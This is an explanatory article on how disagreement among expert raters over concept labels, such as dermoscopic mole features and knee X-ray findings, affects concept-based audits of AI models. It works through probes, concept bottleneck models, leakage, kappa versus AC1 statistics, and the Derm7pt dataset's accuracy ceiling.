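# Expert disagreement over concept labels and its effect on auditing AI systems

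## What a concept audit is and how agreement between raters is measured

A concept audit checks an AI system in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise. A dermatologist examining a mole looks for concepts such as irregular streaks or a blue-white veil, a bluish patch under a whitish haze. A radiologist grading a worn knee looks for bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines concepts as abstract entities that people can understand, that many cases share and that bear directly on the task. An auditor draws up a fixed list of concepts, called the concept vocabulary, and uses it to describe a model's behaviour, errors or internal workings. The auditor might find that a skin model misses melanomas with a blue-white veil, or that a knee model's severity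 grade hardly depends on bone spurs.

A model's inputs are pixels or words that aren't labeled with concepts such as "veil", so people called raters have to look at each case and decide whether the concept is present. Raters may be specialists or paid crowd workers, and the auditor usually treats their labels as correct (the reference standard). But raters disagree, even when they are specialists. How this disagreement affects an audit depends on whether the auditor uses the labels to sort the model's errors, to search its internal activations for a concept, or to build a model that has to compute its answer from concepts.

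### Comparing errors with and without a concept

In the simplest audit, the auditor runs the model on labelled cases, splits the cases by whether the raters found the concept, and compares the model's error rates in the two groups. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs of moles, and a dermatologist sees a blue-white veil in 20 of them. The model errs on 8 of those 20 (40%) and on 8 of the other 80 (10%), so the auditor reports that the model has a problem with veils. A stricter colleague then labels the same photographs and rejects the veil in 5 of the 20, all of which the model got wrong. On her labels, the error rates are 3 in 15 (20%) and 13 in 85 (about 15%). The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 5, although the model's outputs are the same. Placing all five disputed photographs among the model's errors exaggerates the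 effect a little, but perhaps not by much, because a photograph that is hard for a dermatologist may well be hard for the model too.

### Reading a concept from a model's activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. An auditor can test whether a concept is readable from those numbers. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the usual method. The auditor feeds the network positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which do not, and records one layer's activations for each. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector". The auditor can then shift the activations of zebra pictures along the vector for "stripes" and check whether the network's probability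 for "zebra" goes up.

Classifiers trained on activations in this way are called probes. Human labels are used to train the probe and normally also to test it. Two raters with different ideas of an irregular streak will produce different probes from the same frozen network. A poor score could mean that the network has no internal counterpart of the concept, or that the labels are too inconsistent for any classifier to learn. Even a good score doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The probe is trained separately from the network, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, it may pick up a correlation between activations and concept that the network doesn't use.

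### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of searching a finished model for concepts, developers can build the concepts in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up an older idea from face and animal recognition and gave it its present name and form. A concept bottleneck model computes

y = f(g(x)),

where x is the input, g turns it into one score per concept, and f computes the answer y from those scores and nothing else.

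The medical example is grading arthritis from knee X-rays. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, and included 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. The function g predicts ten concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing at different places in the knee. The function f then computes the severity of the arthritis from these concepts on a four-level scale. The bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network trained to predict the grade directly from the X-ray. Their concept scores also correlated better with the radiologists' labels than those from probes on the ordinary network, with an average correlation of 0.84 against 0.72.

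The design allows interventions, in which a person corrects a predicted concept and the model recomputes its answer. If the model scores a bone spur as present but a radiologist sees that it is an artefact of the image, she sets that score to "absent", and f produces a new grade. She has changed only a value inside the model, so the result shows how the grade depends on that value, not how surgically removing a spur would affect the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Replacing just two of them cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

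The labels are used to train g, to score its predictions, and to stand in for the correcting expert in the simulation, so it matters where they came from. Two radiologists read each X-ray for the overall grade and for joint space narrowing, and a third reader settled certain kinds of discrepancy. A single reader labeled all the other concepts. Patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee had no reading for those other concepts, and the researchers recorded those concepts as absent. That is a reasonable guess, but an auditor would expect the labels to be observations. The researchers also dropped eight of the eighteen available concepts, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked them and the model could not learn them from so few examples. An audit that uses only the remaining concepts cannot reveal that the model mishandles cysts.

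### Leakage

Concept scores often contain more than the concepts they are named after, but an auditor who reads them as an explanation assumes they don't. Leakage is information about the answer that passes through the concept scores, or around them, and isn't part of the named concepts.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope). Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the model's concepts covers that. In training, the model can learn to store hints of spread in its score for tumour grade, because doing so improves the recommendations. A doctor who then corrects the grade also overwrites those hints, and the recommendation changes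 for reasons unrelated to grade.

They define this kind of leakage with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write C for the human concept label, Ĉ for the model's score and Y for the correct answer. There is leakage from the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

that is, when the score is more informative about the answer than the label is. A score can also carry surplus information about other concepts. In a toy problem with two yes/no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if either was present, Parisini and colleagues trained one model with very little weight on getting the concepts right. Its scores for the first concept ended up distributed more like the answer than like the concept. The knee models had already shown what this does to interventions: in a version that Koh and colleagues trained with a low weight on concepts, replacing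 the predicted concepts with the recorded ones made the grades slightly worse.

High accuracy does not rule out leakage, since leakage tends to raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for leakage. It ranks the concepts by how closely their human labels correlate with the answer, then predicts the answer from the least correlated ones. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the human labels do, the scores must contain extra information.

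*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign, and its definition of leakage includes any side channel that lets f see the input directly. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a strict bottleneck will be bad at recognising reptiles, while a leaky model can still respond properly to interventions if its developers train it to answer well when all its concepts are corrected. This is a fair defence of leaky models as tools, but it helps an auditor less, because an auditor wants to identify which concepts produced the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that a user cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning from its scores, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete vocabulary, leaky or not.

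Disagreement between raters can affect both leakage and its measurement. If developers drop a concept because raters cannot agree on it, the vocabulary becomes less complete, and Parisini and colleagues list incompleteness among the main causes of leakage. The inequality also depends on the raters, since C consists of the labels they recorded. Careless labels for bone spurs carry less information about the arthritis than the spurs themselves do. A model that has learned to recognise spurs better than its raters could therefore satisfy the inequality, and count as leaky, even if its score reflects only spurs.

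### Measuring agreement

To find out how far the labels can be trusted, an auditor has several raters label the same cases independently. The plainest summary is raw agreement: for each case, take the share of pairs of raters who gave the same label, then average over the cases. With r raters of whom n vote "yes", the share for one case is

[n(n − 1) + (r − n)(r − n − 1)] / [r(r − 1)].

Here is a small example with three raters, four cases and one concept.

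| Case | "Yes" votes | "No" votes | Share of agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Raw agreement is (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/4, or 0.67. That sounds respectable until one remembers that raters tossing coins would reach 0.5. Chance-corrected measures deal with this by taking the form

(A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is raw agreement and E is the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The measures differ in how they estimate E.

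Fleiss' kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, presents as the extension of the older two-rater kappa to any number of raters, estimates chance from how often each label occurs. Let p be the share of "yes" among all votes. Two votes drawn at random from the whole pile are both "yes" with probability p² and both "no" with probability (1 − p)², so

E = p² + (1 − p)².

The other common choice is AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed on the premise that raters guess only some of the time. When at least one of two raters is guessing between two labels, they agree with probability 1/2. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the votes split evenly and falls to 0 when all votes are the same. Multiplying the two gives

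E = 2p(1 − p).

In the example, 6 of the 12 votes are "yes", so p = 0.5. E is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for Fleiss' kappa and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for AC1. Both measures therefore equal (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

Fleiss' kappa and AC1 match here only because the votes are balanced. Their chance terms always add up to 1, and for a very rare or very common concept, Fleiss' term approaches 1 while AC1's approaches 0. Gwet gives an example with 125 cases. Both raters say "plus" in 118 of them, only the first does in 5, only the second does in 2, and they never both say "minus". Raw agreement is 0.944, and p, the share of "plus" votes, is 0.972. Chance agreement is 0.946 under Fleiss' formula, which makes kappa slightly negative, at −0.03. Under AC1, chance agreement is 0.054 and the coefficient is 0.94.

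The low kappa matters for a concept audit, though Gwet regards it as a paradox because these raters plainly agree most of the time. If "minus" means "concept present", the first rater finds the concept in 2 cases and the second finds it in 5, with no overlap. An auditor comparing the model's errors with and without the concept would therefore have an entirely different set of concept-present cases depending on whose labels she used. AC1 reflects the match on nearly all the labels, while kappa reflects the lack of any shared positive case. Readers can see both facts if the auditor reports both coefficients and the number of positive cases on which the raters agreed.

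Kappa values are customarily described in words, from "poor" to "almost perfect", but James notes that the thresholds have never been universally accepted. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against applying those words to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values do not mean the same thing. Agreement also depends on which cases are rated. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish breast pathologists reviewed 10 biopsies on which local groups had already failed to reach consensus. The result reflects agreement on the hardest cases, and the same pathologists would probably agree more on routine ones.

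### Four sources of disagreement

Raters can part ways for quite different reasons.

Some disagreements are mistakes. A tired rater clicks the wrong box or overlooks a streak, and would change the label if someone pointed it out. Such mistakes, and wavering between labels, are not rare. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that people contradicted their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

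Sometimes a case does not contain enough information for raters to label it correctly. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2021), nine breast pathologists graded 425 slides, and the researchers excluded 12 slides because most of the pathologists had noted quality problems. Even a sharp image can be insufficient. Some of the knee labels had fractional grades that recorded change between visits, and no one could work out those grades from a single X-ray.

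In other cases the definitions overlap. Koh and colleagues also worked with a set of bird photographs in which some crowd workers called a belly red and others called the same belly rufous, a reddish brown, although both words fitted it.

The last source of disagreement is a difference in thresholds or weights. Raters may share a definition and see the same things, yet draw the line in different places. Among the nine pathologists, some tended to grade low and others high. Breast pathology has recognised "grey zones", such as the one between an abnormal growth of duct cells and the mildest form of early cancer. The criteria there allow different but defensible readings, according to *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*. With a composite concept such as "weak management" in a bank, raters may also weigh the same facts differently. A contested label is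 one on which competent raters differ after seeing the same case, unless the difference comes from a slip that the rater would take back.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw a similar division from a review of 132 publications and ten interviews. They list error, impossibility, ambiguity and subjectivity, and add a fifth source for labels that come from the wrong kind of rater, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences. These sources call for different remedies. Feedback helps with slips, and clearer instructions help where definitions overlap, but neither helps when a photograph is too blurred to label. They cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, though the task was more likely at fault.

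A single agreement figure does not show why raters disagreed. In the example with three raters, the one who dissented in case 2 may have made a mistake, guessed at a blurred image, read the definition differently, or set a stricter threshold. Each of these would produce the same votes and the same figure of 0.33. High agreement does not show that the labels are correct either, since raters can all misread a concept in the same way.

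If one rater says "yes" far more often than the others on the same cases, that rater may have a lower threshold. Giving raters the same cases again some weeks later also helps, because a slip will probably not recur on the same case, while a rater with a settled threshold should give the same answer twice. This separates stable differences from unstable ones, but it can't distinguish all four sources of disagreement, because a blurred image can also make a careful rater waver. Few researchers repeat cases this way. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether raters agreed with themselves.

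## Dermoscopy experts and 31 features of moles

A dermoscope is a hand-held magnifier with a built-in light that lets a doctor see structures just beneath the surface of the skin. Doctors use it mainly to tell melanomas, which can be deadly, from nevi, the ordinary moles that most people have. They have named the structures they see. A pigment network is a mesh of brown lines, globules are rounded brown clumps, and peppering is a scatter of fine blue-grey dots. Shiny white streaks are short white lines, parallel or at right angles to each other, visible only under polarised light.

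Auditors can use these names as a ready-made concept vocabulary. Most of them have written definitions, doctors already combine them in checklists for melanoma, and researchers have measured how strongly many of them are associated with cancer. AI developers use them too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a melanoma system for which 14 dermatologists labelled 3,611 images. They picked features from a fixed dermoscopic list and marked where they saw them, and the model learned to predict the features and to infer a diagnosis. The dermatologists knew the diagnosis while they were labelling, which may have influenced their choices, since someone who knows that a mole is a melanoma will probably look harder for streaks.

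Dermatologists have not settled on one vocabulary for these features. They have two naming systems, one metaphorical ("blue-white veil") and one descriptive ("structureless zone, blue"). In *Standardization of terminology in dermoscopy/dermatoscopy* (2016), an international panel accepted both and proposed a dictionary of both. The panel asked for definitions of the metaphors and advised against synonyms and new metaphors, but conceded that a consensus does not guarantee that anyone will follow it.

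### Twenty experts and 248 hand-picked images

Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, tested 31 features from that consensus. They gave the experts favourable conditions by using exemplars, which were sharp images in which the sender was absolutely confident that a given feature was present. Twenty-five leading dermoscopists sent 964 images, and three of the researchers chose ten per feature. Too few raters finished one batch, so it was excluded, leaving eight images per feature, or 248 in all.

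Twenty experts, each with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, rated the images in groups of five, so each image had five raters. Without knowing the diagnosis, they recorded which of the 31 features were present in each image and marked where. They received no definitions of the features, so the results include any differences in how they understood the terms.

The raters recorded features 4,507 times. In 22.4% of these cases, nobody else in the group of five recorded the feature in that image. On the exemplar images, Liopyris and colleagues found good to excellent agreement for 14 of the 31 features. Agreement was excellent, defined as an AC1 above 0.75, for eight of them: peppering, shiny white streaks, typical network, irregular blotch, negative network, irregular globules, dotted vessels and blue-white veil. All but typical network are among 14 features that earlier research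 had linked to melanoma. That is encouraging for an auditor, but the other seven melanoma features fell short of excellent agreement on images chosen to show them clearly.

A good agreement score did not always mean that the raters recognised the feature. Branched streaks, the broken lines of an interrupted network, had an AC1 of 0.68. Yet on average fewer than one of the five raters marked them in the images submitted as examples, and no more than three raters saw them in any of the 248 images. The raters mostly agreed that the feature was absent from images in which another expert had been certain of it. Milky-red globules, with an AC1 of 0.51, showed the same pattern. An auditor who kept both concepts because of their scores would have almost no images that her raters agreed contained either feature.

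### Shiny white streaks under two statistics

For shiny white streaks, Liopyris and colleagues report 90% raw agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of −0.05 and an AC1 of 0.89. The raw agreement and AC1 suggest that raters label this concept very reliably, but the kappa suggests that they agree no more often than they would by chance.

A simple pattern of votes reproduces all three numbers. It is a reconstruction, not published data. Suppose that the eight exemplar images received five votes each and that 38 of the 40 votes were "present", with the two dissents on different images. Six images are then unanimous, and in each of the other two the share of agreeing pairs is 0.6. Raw agreement is

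(6 × 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.90.

The share of "present" votes is 38/40, or 0.95. Chance agreement for Fleiss' kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

The fit is exact to two decimals, but another table in the paper lists an average of five raters per image marking the streaks. That would mean no rater dissented, which is incompatible with 90% agreement.

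Kappa is negative because the two dissents fell on different images. With so few dissents, kappa can rise only if they fall on the same image. In that case, raw agreement would have been 92.5% and kappa would have risen to 0.21, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.89 to 0.92. Because kappa depends this much on where one vote falls, it is a poor basis for dropping a concept.

The choice of statistic affects how many of the 31 concepts an auditor would keep. If she kept only those that scored above 0.5 on the exemplar images, she would have 14 using AC1 and none using Fleiss' kappa, whose highest value was 0.44, for a rim of brown globules.

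Liopyris and colleagues attributed kappa's low values to its known behaviour when nearly all votes are the same, and relied on AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* relays Gwet's case for AC1, which is that kappa's formula for chance agreement is at fault. Vach and Gerke (2023) disagree in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that AC1 subtracts 2p(1 − p) as chance agreement, but this is also the probability that two independent raters with the same rate p of "yes" votes will *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as votes become more lopsided, even if raw agreement stays the same.

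Their objection has some force here. Two raters who each say "present" 90% of the time without looking at the image will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images. Their AC1 will be (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78, which counts as excellent on the scale that Liopyris and colleagues used. Vach and Gerke also work out the worst case at the same 90% rate, in which the two raters' "absent" votes never coincide. Raw agreement is then 80%, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. These figures match those published for the blue-white veil. Like Geijer and colleagues, Vach and Gerke would not apply words such as "excellent" to AC1.

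None of this means that the experts were guessing. Eight images that all show the same feature can reveal whether raters miss it, but not whether they see it where it isn't. For that, one has to look at the other images, and the supplement to the paper has the counts. The number of images in which a given number of raters saw shiny white streaks was:

| Raters who saw the streaks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
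|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (of 248) | 166 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 13 |

Over all 248 images, Fleiss' kappa comes to about 0.52 and AC1 to about 0.81. If the reconstruction is right, the raters voted "present" 95% of the time on the eight exemplars and 15% of the time on the rest, so they were responding to something in the images. Kappa was near zero on the exemplars because those images hardly varied in whether they showed the feature, and it becomes informative once the set includes images without it.

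The table also shows that, for a concept with this level of agreement, the number of positive images depends heavily on how many raters must mark the feature. An auditor comparing a model's errors on images with and without streaks has 82 positive images if she requires at least one rater, 40 if she requires a majority and 13 if she requires all five.

### Images that nobody chose as exemplars

Audits normally use whatever images a clinic or archive has, so expert agreement on less carefully chosen images matters more for them. Three other studies measured this agreement.

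*Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, 2003) reports a study in which 40 experienced dermoscopists assessed 108 lesions over the internet. All the lesions had looked doubtful to the naked eye, and surgeons had removed them for examination under the microscope. *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) used a website open to doctors and students of any experience. It analyses ratings of 477 lesions by 130 participants, nearly all regular users of dermoscopy, with a median of 12 raters per lesion. It reports agreement as intraclass correlations, which, like kappa, are 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) uses 200 images from the files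 of a melanoma unit in Madrid, about half of them showing melanomas. Its Fleiss' kappas ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks.

| Feature | Argenziano and colleagues, kappa | Carrera and colleagues, intraclass correlation | Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa | Liopyris and colleagues, exemplars only, Fleiss' kappa / AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | – | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.05 / 0.89 |
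| Negative network (pale lines around brown structures) | – | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.09 / 0.81 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.11 / 0.76 |
| Irregular blotch (off-centre or multiple dark patches) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.82 |
| Atypical network | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.06 / 0.58 |

Liopyris and colleagues found that raters identified features more consistently in the exemplar images than in the others, which is to be expected given how the images and raters were chosen. The experts who submitted exemplars had to be certain of the feature, which excluded borderline cases on which raters with different thresholds would disagree. The researchers then selected for image quality, so few raters would have had to guess because an image was unclear. Most of the raters also came from the group of invited experts who had supplied the images, and some may have been rating images they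 had submitted themselves.

They also credit the exemplars with better agreement than in earlier studies. This is harder to establish because the earlier studies did not report AC1. Fleiss' kappa over all 248 images is a fairer comparison. For shiny white streaks, it is about 0.52, against 0.55 in Madrid. For atypical network, the supplement's counts give about 0.43, against 0.42 in Madrid and 0.45 among the 40 dermoscopists of 2003. Kappa is sensitive to the mix of images, which differs between studies, so the match may be partly luck. Still, for these two features, most of the apparent improvement seems to come from using AC1 instead of kappa.

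The low figures from Carrera and colleagues are probably partly due to their participants, who did not have to read the tutorials, and their lesions, which were harder than average. But inexperience cannot explain the 2003 results. Argenziano and colleagues also showed 20 lesions to the same experts twice. For blotches, kappa was 0.21 between experts but 0.67 between an expert's own two readings. For the blue-white veil, the figures were 0.32 and 0.60. Self-agreement on blotches ranged from 0.06 to 1.00 across experts, but overall they disagreed with each other much more than with themselves. Slips and blurred images would reduce both kinds of agreement, so much of the disagreement must come from stable differences in the definitions or thresholds that experts use, which more careful labelling would not remove.

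Doctors agreed more on the diagnosis than on most of the features supposed to support it. In the 2003 study, kappa for diagnosis by pattern analysis was 0.55. Carrera and colleagues discuss one explanation, that experts form an overall impression first and then look for features to fit it. Carrera's team therefore asked its own participants for features but not a diagnosis.

Experts also agreed comparatively well on overall organisation. Architectural disorder, a rating of how chaotic a lesion looks, had an intraclass correlation of 0.43, and the odds of melanoma were 6.6 times higher with marked disorder than with none. In Madrid, asymmetry of structure had a kappa of 0.49. An auditor who selects concepts by agreement will therefore tend to choose broad ones. These are useful for predicting melanoma, but an auditor who finds that a model responds to disorder still knows little about which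 structures in the image it is using.

### Agreeing that a feature is there, but not where

Auditors often want to know whether a model uses the right part of the image. To check this, they need raters to agree on where a feature is, as well as whether it is present.

Liopyris and colleagues used software to divide each image into about 1,000 small patches of similar colour, and the raters marked the patches in which they saw each feature. They disagreed on 81.5% of the 47,524 patches they marked. Even for the features with the best agreement on presence, the raters agreed much less on location. In the exemplar images for typical network, at least three of the five raters chose 76% of the patches that anyone marked as that feature, and all five chose 36%. For shiny white streaks the figures were 53% and 15%, and for the blue-white veil 48% and 11%. On average, more than four of the five raters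 reported comma vessels, which are short curved blood vessels, but all five agreed on only 3% of the marked patches. For ten features, there was no patch that all five marked.

Some of this is disagreement about edges. Two raters may have the same veil in mind even if one shades generously and the other marks only its core. The patches can add to the disagreement, because the software draws their borders along changes in contrast, and a pigment network has many of those. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, found that people differed even when tracing the border of the whole lesion, which is a much simpler outline.

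When raters mark quite separate places, their matching "present" votes may refer to different structures, which a yes/no agreement figure doesn't show. If an auditor finds that a heat map of the model's attention poorly matches one expert's markings, she should first check how well a second expert's markings match them. For comma vessels, a model could miss most of the patches one expert marked and still match them at least as well as a second expert's markings do.

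Discarding the images on which raters disagree can bias the test. Abhishek and colleagues found that agreement on a lesion's outline was associated with whether the lesion was malignant, so removing low-agreement images would change the share of melanomas. Carrera and colleagues let participants answer "unable to determine", and for contour symmetry participants did so in 2.5% of melanoma evaluations and 0.7% of nevus evaluations.

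### Merging four networks into one

When experts agree poorly on a feature, developers and auditors can drop it or merge it with the features that raters confuse it with. Liopyris and colleagues suggest that broadened network, delicate network and tan peripheral areas may need to be dropped. The four versions of pigment network on the list illustrate the drawbacks of both options.

| Feature | What defines it | Usual association | Raw agreement | AC1 |
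|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical network | Lines of even colour, thickness and spacing | Nevus | 86% | 0.83 |
| Atypical network | Lines that vary more, or are grey or disorganised | Melanoma | 70% | 0.58 |
| Broadened network | Widened lines | Melanoma | 38% | −0.19 |
| Delicate network | Fine, thin lines | Neither | 48% | −0.03 |
| Any network (merged) | Any of the above | – | 100% | 1.00 |

The markings show which features the raters confused. Liopyris and colleagues compared the patches that one rater marked for one feature with those that another rater marked for a different feature. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared patches divided by the sum of the two raters' patch counts. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical markings. Four pairs of network features had high overlap. The names of the last pair come from the paper's text,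 because its table lists broadened and atypical network twice.

| One rater marked | Another rater marked | Times | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | Typical network | 92 | 0.53 |
| Atypical network | Broadened network | 85 | 0.58 |
| Delicate network | Typical network | 67 | 0.64 |
| Broadened network | Typical network | 33 | 0.66 |

The glossary helps explain the clash between "atypical" and "broadened". In descriptive terms, a broadened network has thick reticular lines, while an atypical network has reticular lines that are thick *or* vary in colour. Every broadened network therefore also meets the definition of an atypical one. Two experts could follow the glossary and choose different labels for the same network, although the software allowed them to choose both.

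The definitions of typical and atypical network exclude each other. When one expert calls a patch of network even and another calls it uneven, they see the same lines but disagree about how much variation is too much. Regular and irregular globules have the same problem. Raters gave these two labels to largely the same area 31 times, with an overlap of 0.72, although regular globules suggest a benign mole and irregular ones suggest melanoma. Liopyris and colleagues leave open how much of the overlap in their data comes from vague definitions, differences in perception or features that really occur together.

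Merging removes all these disputes, which is why agreement on "any network" reached 100%. It worked nearly as well for globules, whose merged AC1 was 0.90. It barely helped with dots, where AC1 was 0.20 for regular dots, 0.28 for irregular dots and 0.29 for the merged category. So the raters must have disagreed about whether dots were present, not just about how they were arranged. Trying a merger is therefore an easy way to find out where a disagreement lies, even if the auditor then keeps the original concepts.

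The perfect score for networks comes from exemplar images, in which an expert had already been certain that some kind of network was present. Every vote was probably "present", in which case Fleiss' kappa is 0/0, or undefined, and the 1.0 in the paper can only be a convention. On the more difficult lesions studied by Carrera and colleagues, the intraclass correlation for whether there was any network was 0.39, about twice the figure for typical (0.19) or atypical network (0.21) but still far from full agreement.

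Merging typical and atypical network into one feature loses information about melanoma. In the 2003 study, raters saw an atypical network in 77% of their assessments of melanomas and 27% of their assessments of other moles. They saw a typical network in 9% and 32%. Combined, the figures are 86% and 59%, a much weaker contrast. In the data of Carrera and colleagues, the contrast nearly vanishes and changes direction, with some network in 68% of evaluations of melanomas and 72% of evaluations of nevi. Yet in the same data, the odds of melanoma were 2.8 times higher with an atypical network than with a typical one, so "atypical" was still useful as a warning sign even though raters disagreed over it.

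A less drastic merger would join broadened to atypical and delicate to typical. This would keep the contrast that matters for melanoma and remove the disagreements within each new group. It would not resolve the most frequent disagreement, between atypical and typical (92 cases), or the one between broadened and typical (33 cases). Liopyris and colleagues do not report agreement for such a grouping. Deleting broadened network, as they suggest, would remove a feature linked to melanoma, though many of those lesions would presumably still be labelled atypical.

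With the fully merged list, an audit can no longer detect that a model does worse on atypical networks, the most suspicious kind. Suppose a model classifies 100 lesions with a network, 25 atypical and 75 typical, and gets 10 of the atypical ones (40%) and 5 of the typical ones (7%) wrong. With the merged list, the auditor sees only a 15% error rate for lesions with a network. If the model also gets 15% of lesions without a network wrong, the auditor will find no difference between the two groups.

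Looking inside the model doesn't help if the labels are merged as well. A probe trained on "network" can show that the activations encode a mesh of lines, but not whether they encode that the mesh is uneven. In a concept bottleneck model, unevenness still helps to predict melanoma, so training will tend to push it into the "network" score as leakage. A dermatologist who sees an uneven network and wants to correct the model can then change only whether a network is present, which is already set to "yes".

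## Identical checklist labels, different diagnoses: the Derm7pt melanoma dataset

To measure agreement between raters, an auditor needs at least two sets of labels for the same images. Derm7pt, a skin lesion dataset that developers often use to test concept bottleneck models, has only one set. An auditor can still search it for lesions with identical concept labels but different diagnoses. A model that relies on the labels alone must misdiagnose some of those lesions.

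Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018) introduced the dataset in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*. Its 1,011 lesions come from an atlas for teaching doctors, which Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019) describe in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*. They count 252 melanomas, 575 nevi of various kinds, and 184 other lesions, such as seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless, wart-like growths).

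Each lesion in Derm7pt has a label for each of the seven criteria in a 1998 melanoma checklist. According to *Seven Point Checklist*, by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, the checklist's developers compared 117 melanomas with 225 atypical nevi. They gave two points to criteria with an odds ratio for melanoma above 5 and one point to the rest. A lesion with three or more points is considered suspicious. This rule flagged 95% of the melanomas and 25% of the nevi.

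| Criterion | Possible labels | Labels that score | Points | Lesions that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 3 | Atypical | 2 | 230 |
| Blue-white veil | 2 | Present | 2 | 195 |
| Blood vessels | 8 | Dotted, linear irregular | 2 | 71 |
| Streaks | 3 | Irregular | 1 | 251 |
| Dots and globules | 3 | Irregular | 1 | 448 |
| Pigmentation | 5 | Diffuse irregular, localised irregular | 1 | 305 |
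| Regression (scar-like white areas or blue, peppery ones) | 4 | Any except absent | 1 | 253 |

### From label profiles to an accuracy ceiling

*Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) groups the lesions by their complete set of seven labels, called a concept profile. The table allows 8,640 profiles, of which 305 occur. In 255 of these, either every lesion is a melanoma or none is. The other 50 profiles contain both melanomas and other lesions, and cover 306 images, or 30% of the dataset.

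One of the mixed profiles consists of irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-white veil. Four images have it, two of them showing melanomas. A classifier that receives only the seven labels gets the same input for all four, so it must give the same answer each time and will be right twice. In general, the best it can do is give each profile its more common diagnosis. If profile k contains m_k melanomas and n_k other lesions, and N is the total number of images, the highest possible accuracy is

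(1/N) × Σ max(m_k, n_k).

The 255 unambiguous profiles contribute all of their 705 images to the sum. In the 50 mixed profiles, the more common diagnoses add up to 226 images, which leaves 80 that the classifier must get wrong. The ceiling is therefore

(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 931 / 1,011 = 92.1%.

A lookup table that lists the more common diagnosis for each profile would reach exactly this figure. For comparison, a classifier that always predicted "not melanoma" would be right on 759 of the 1,011 images, or 75.1%.

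The ceiling is optimistic because the lookup table is scored on the same images used to build it. A profile with only one image can never contain a conflict, and the 255 unambiguous profiles average fewer than three images each. With more lesions, some would probably turn out to be mixed. A real model also has to classify images it wasn't trained on. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a Derm7pt bottleneck model was right 69.0% of the time. Replacing its predicted concepts with the clinicians' labels, on images where a correction seemed likely to change the answer, raised this to 83.8%, still well below the 92.1% ceiling.

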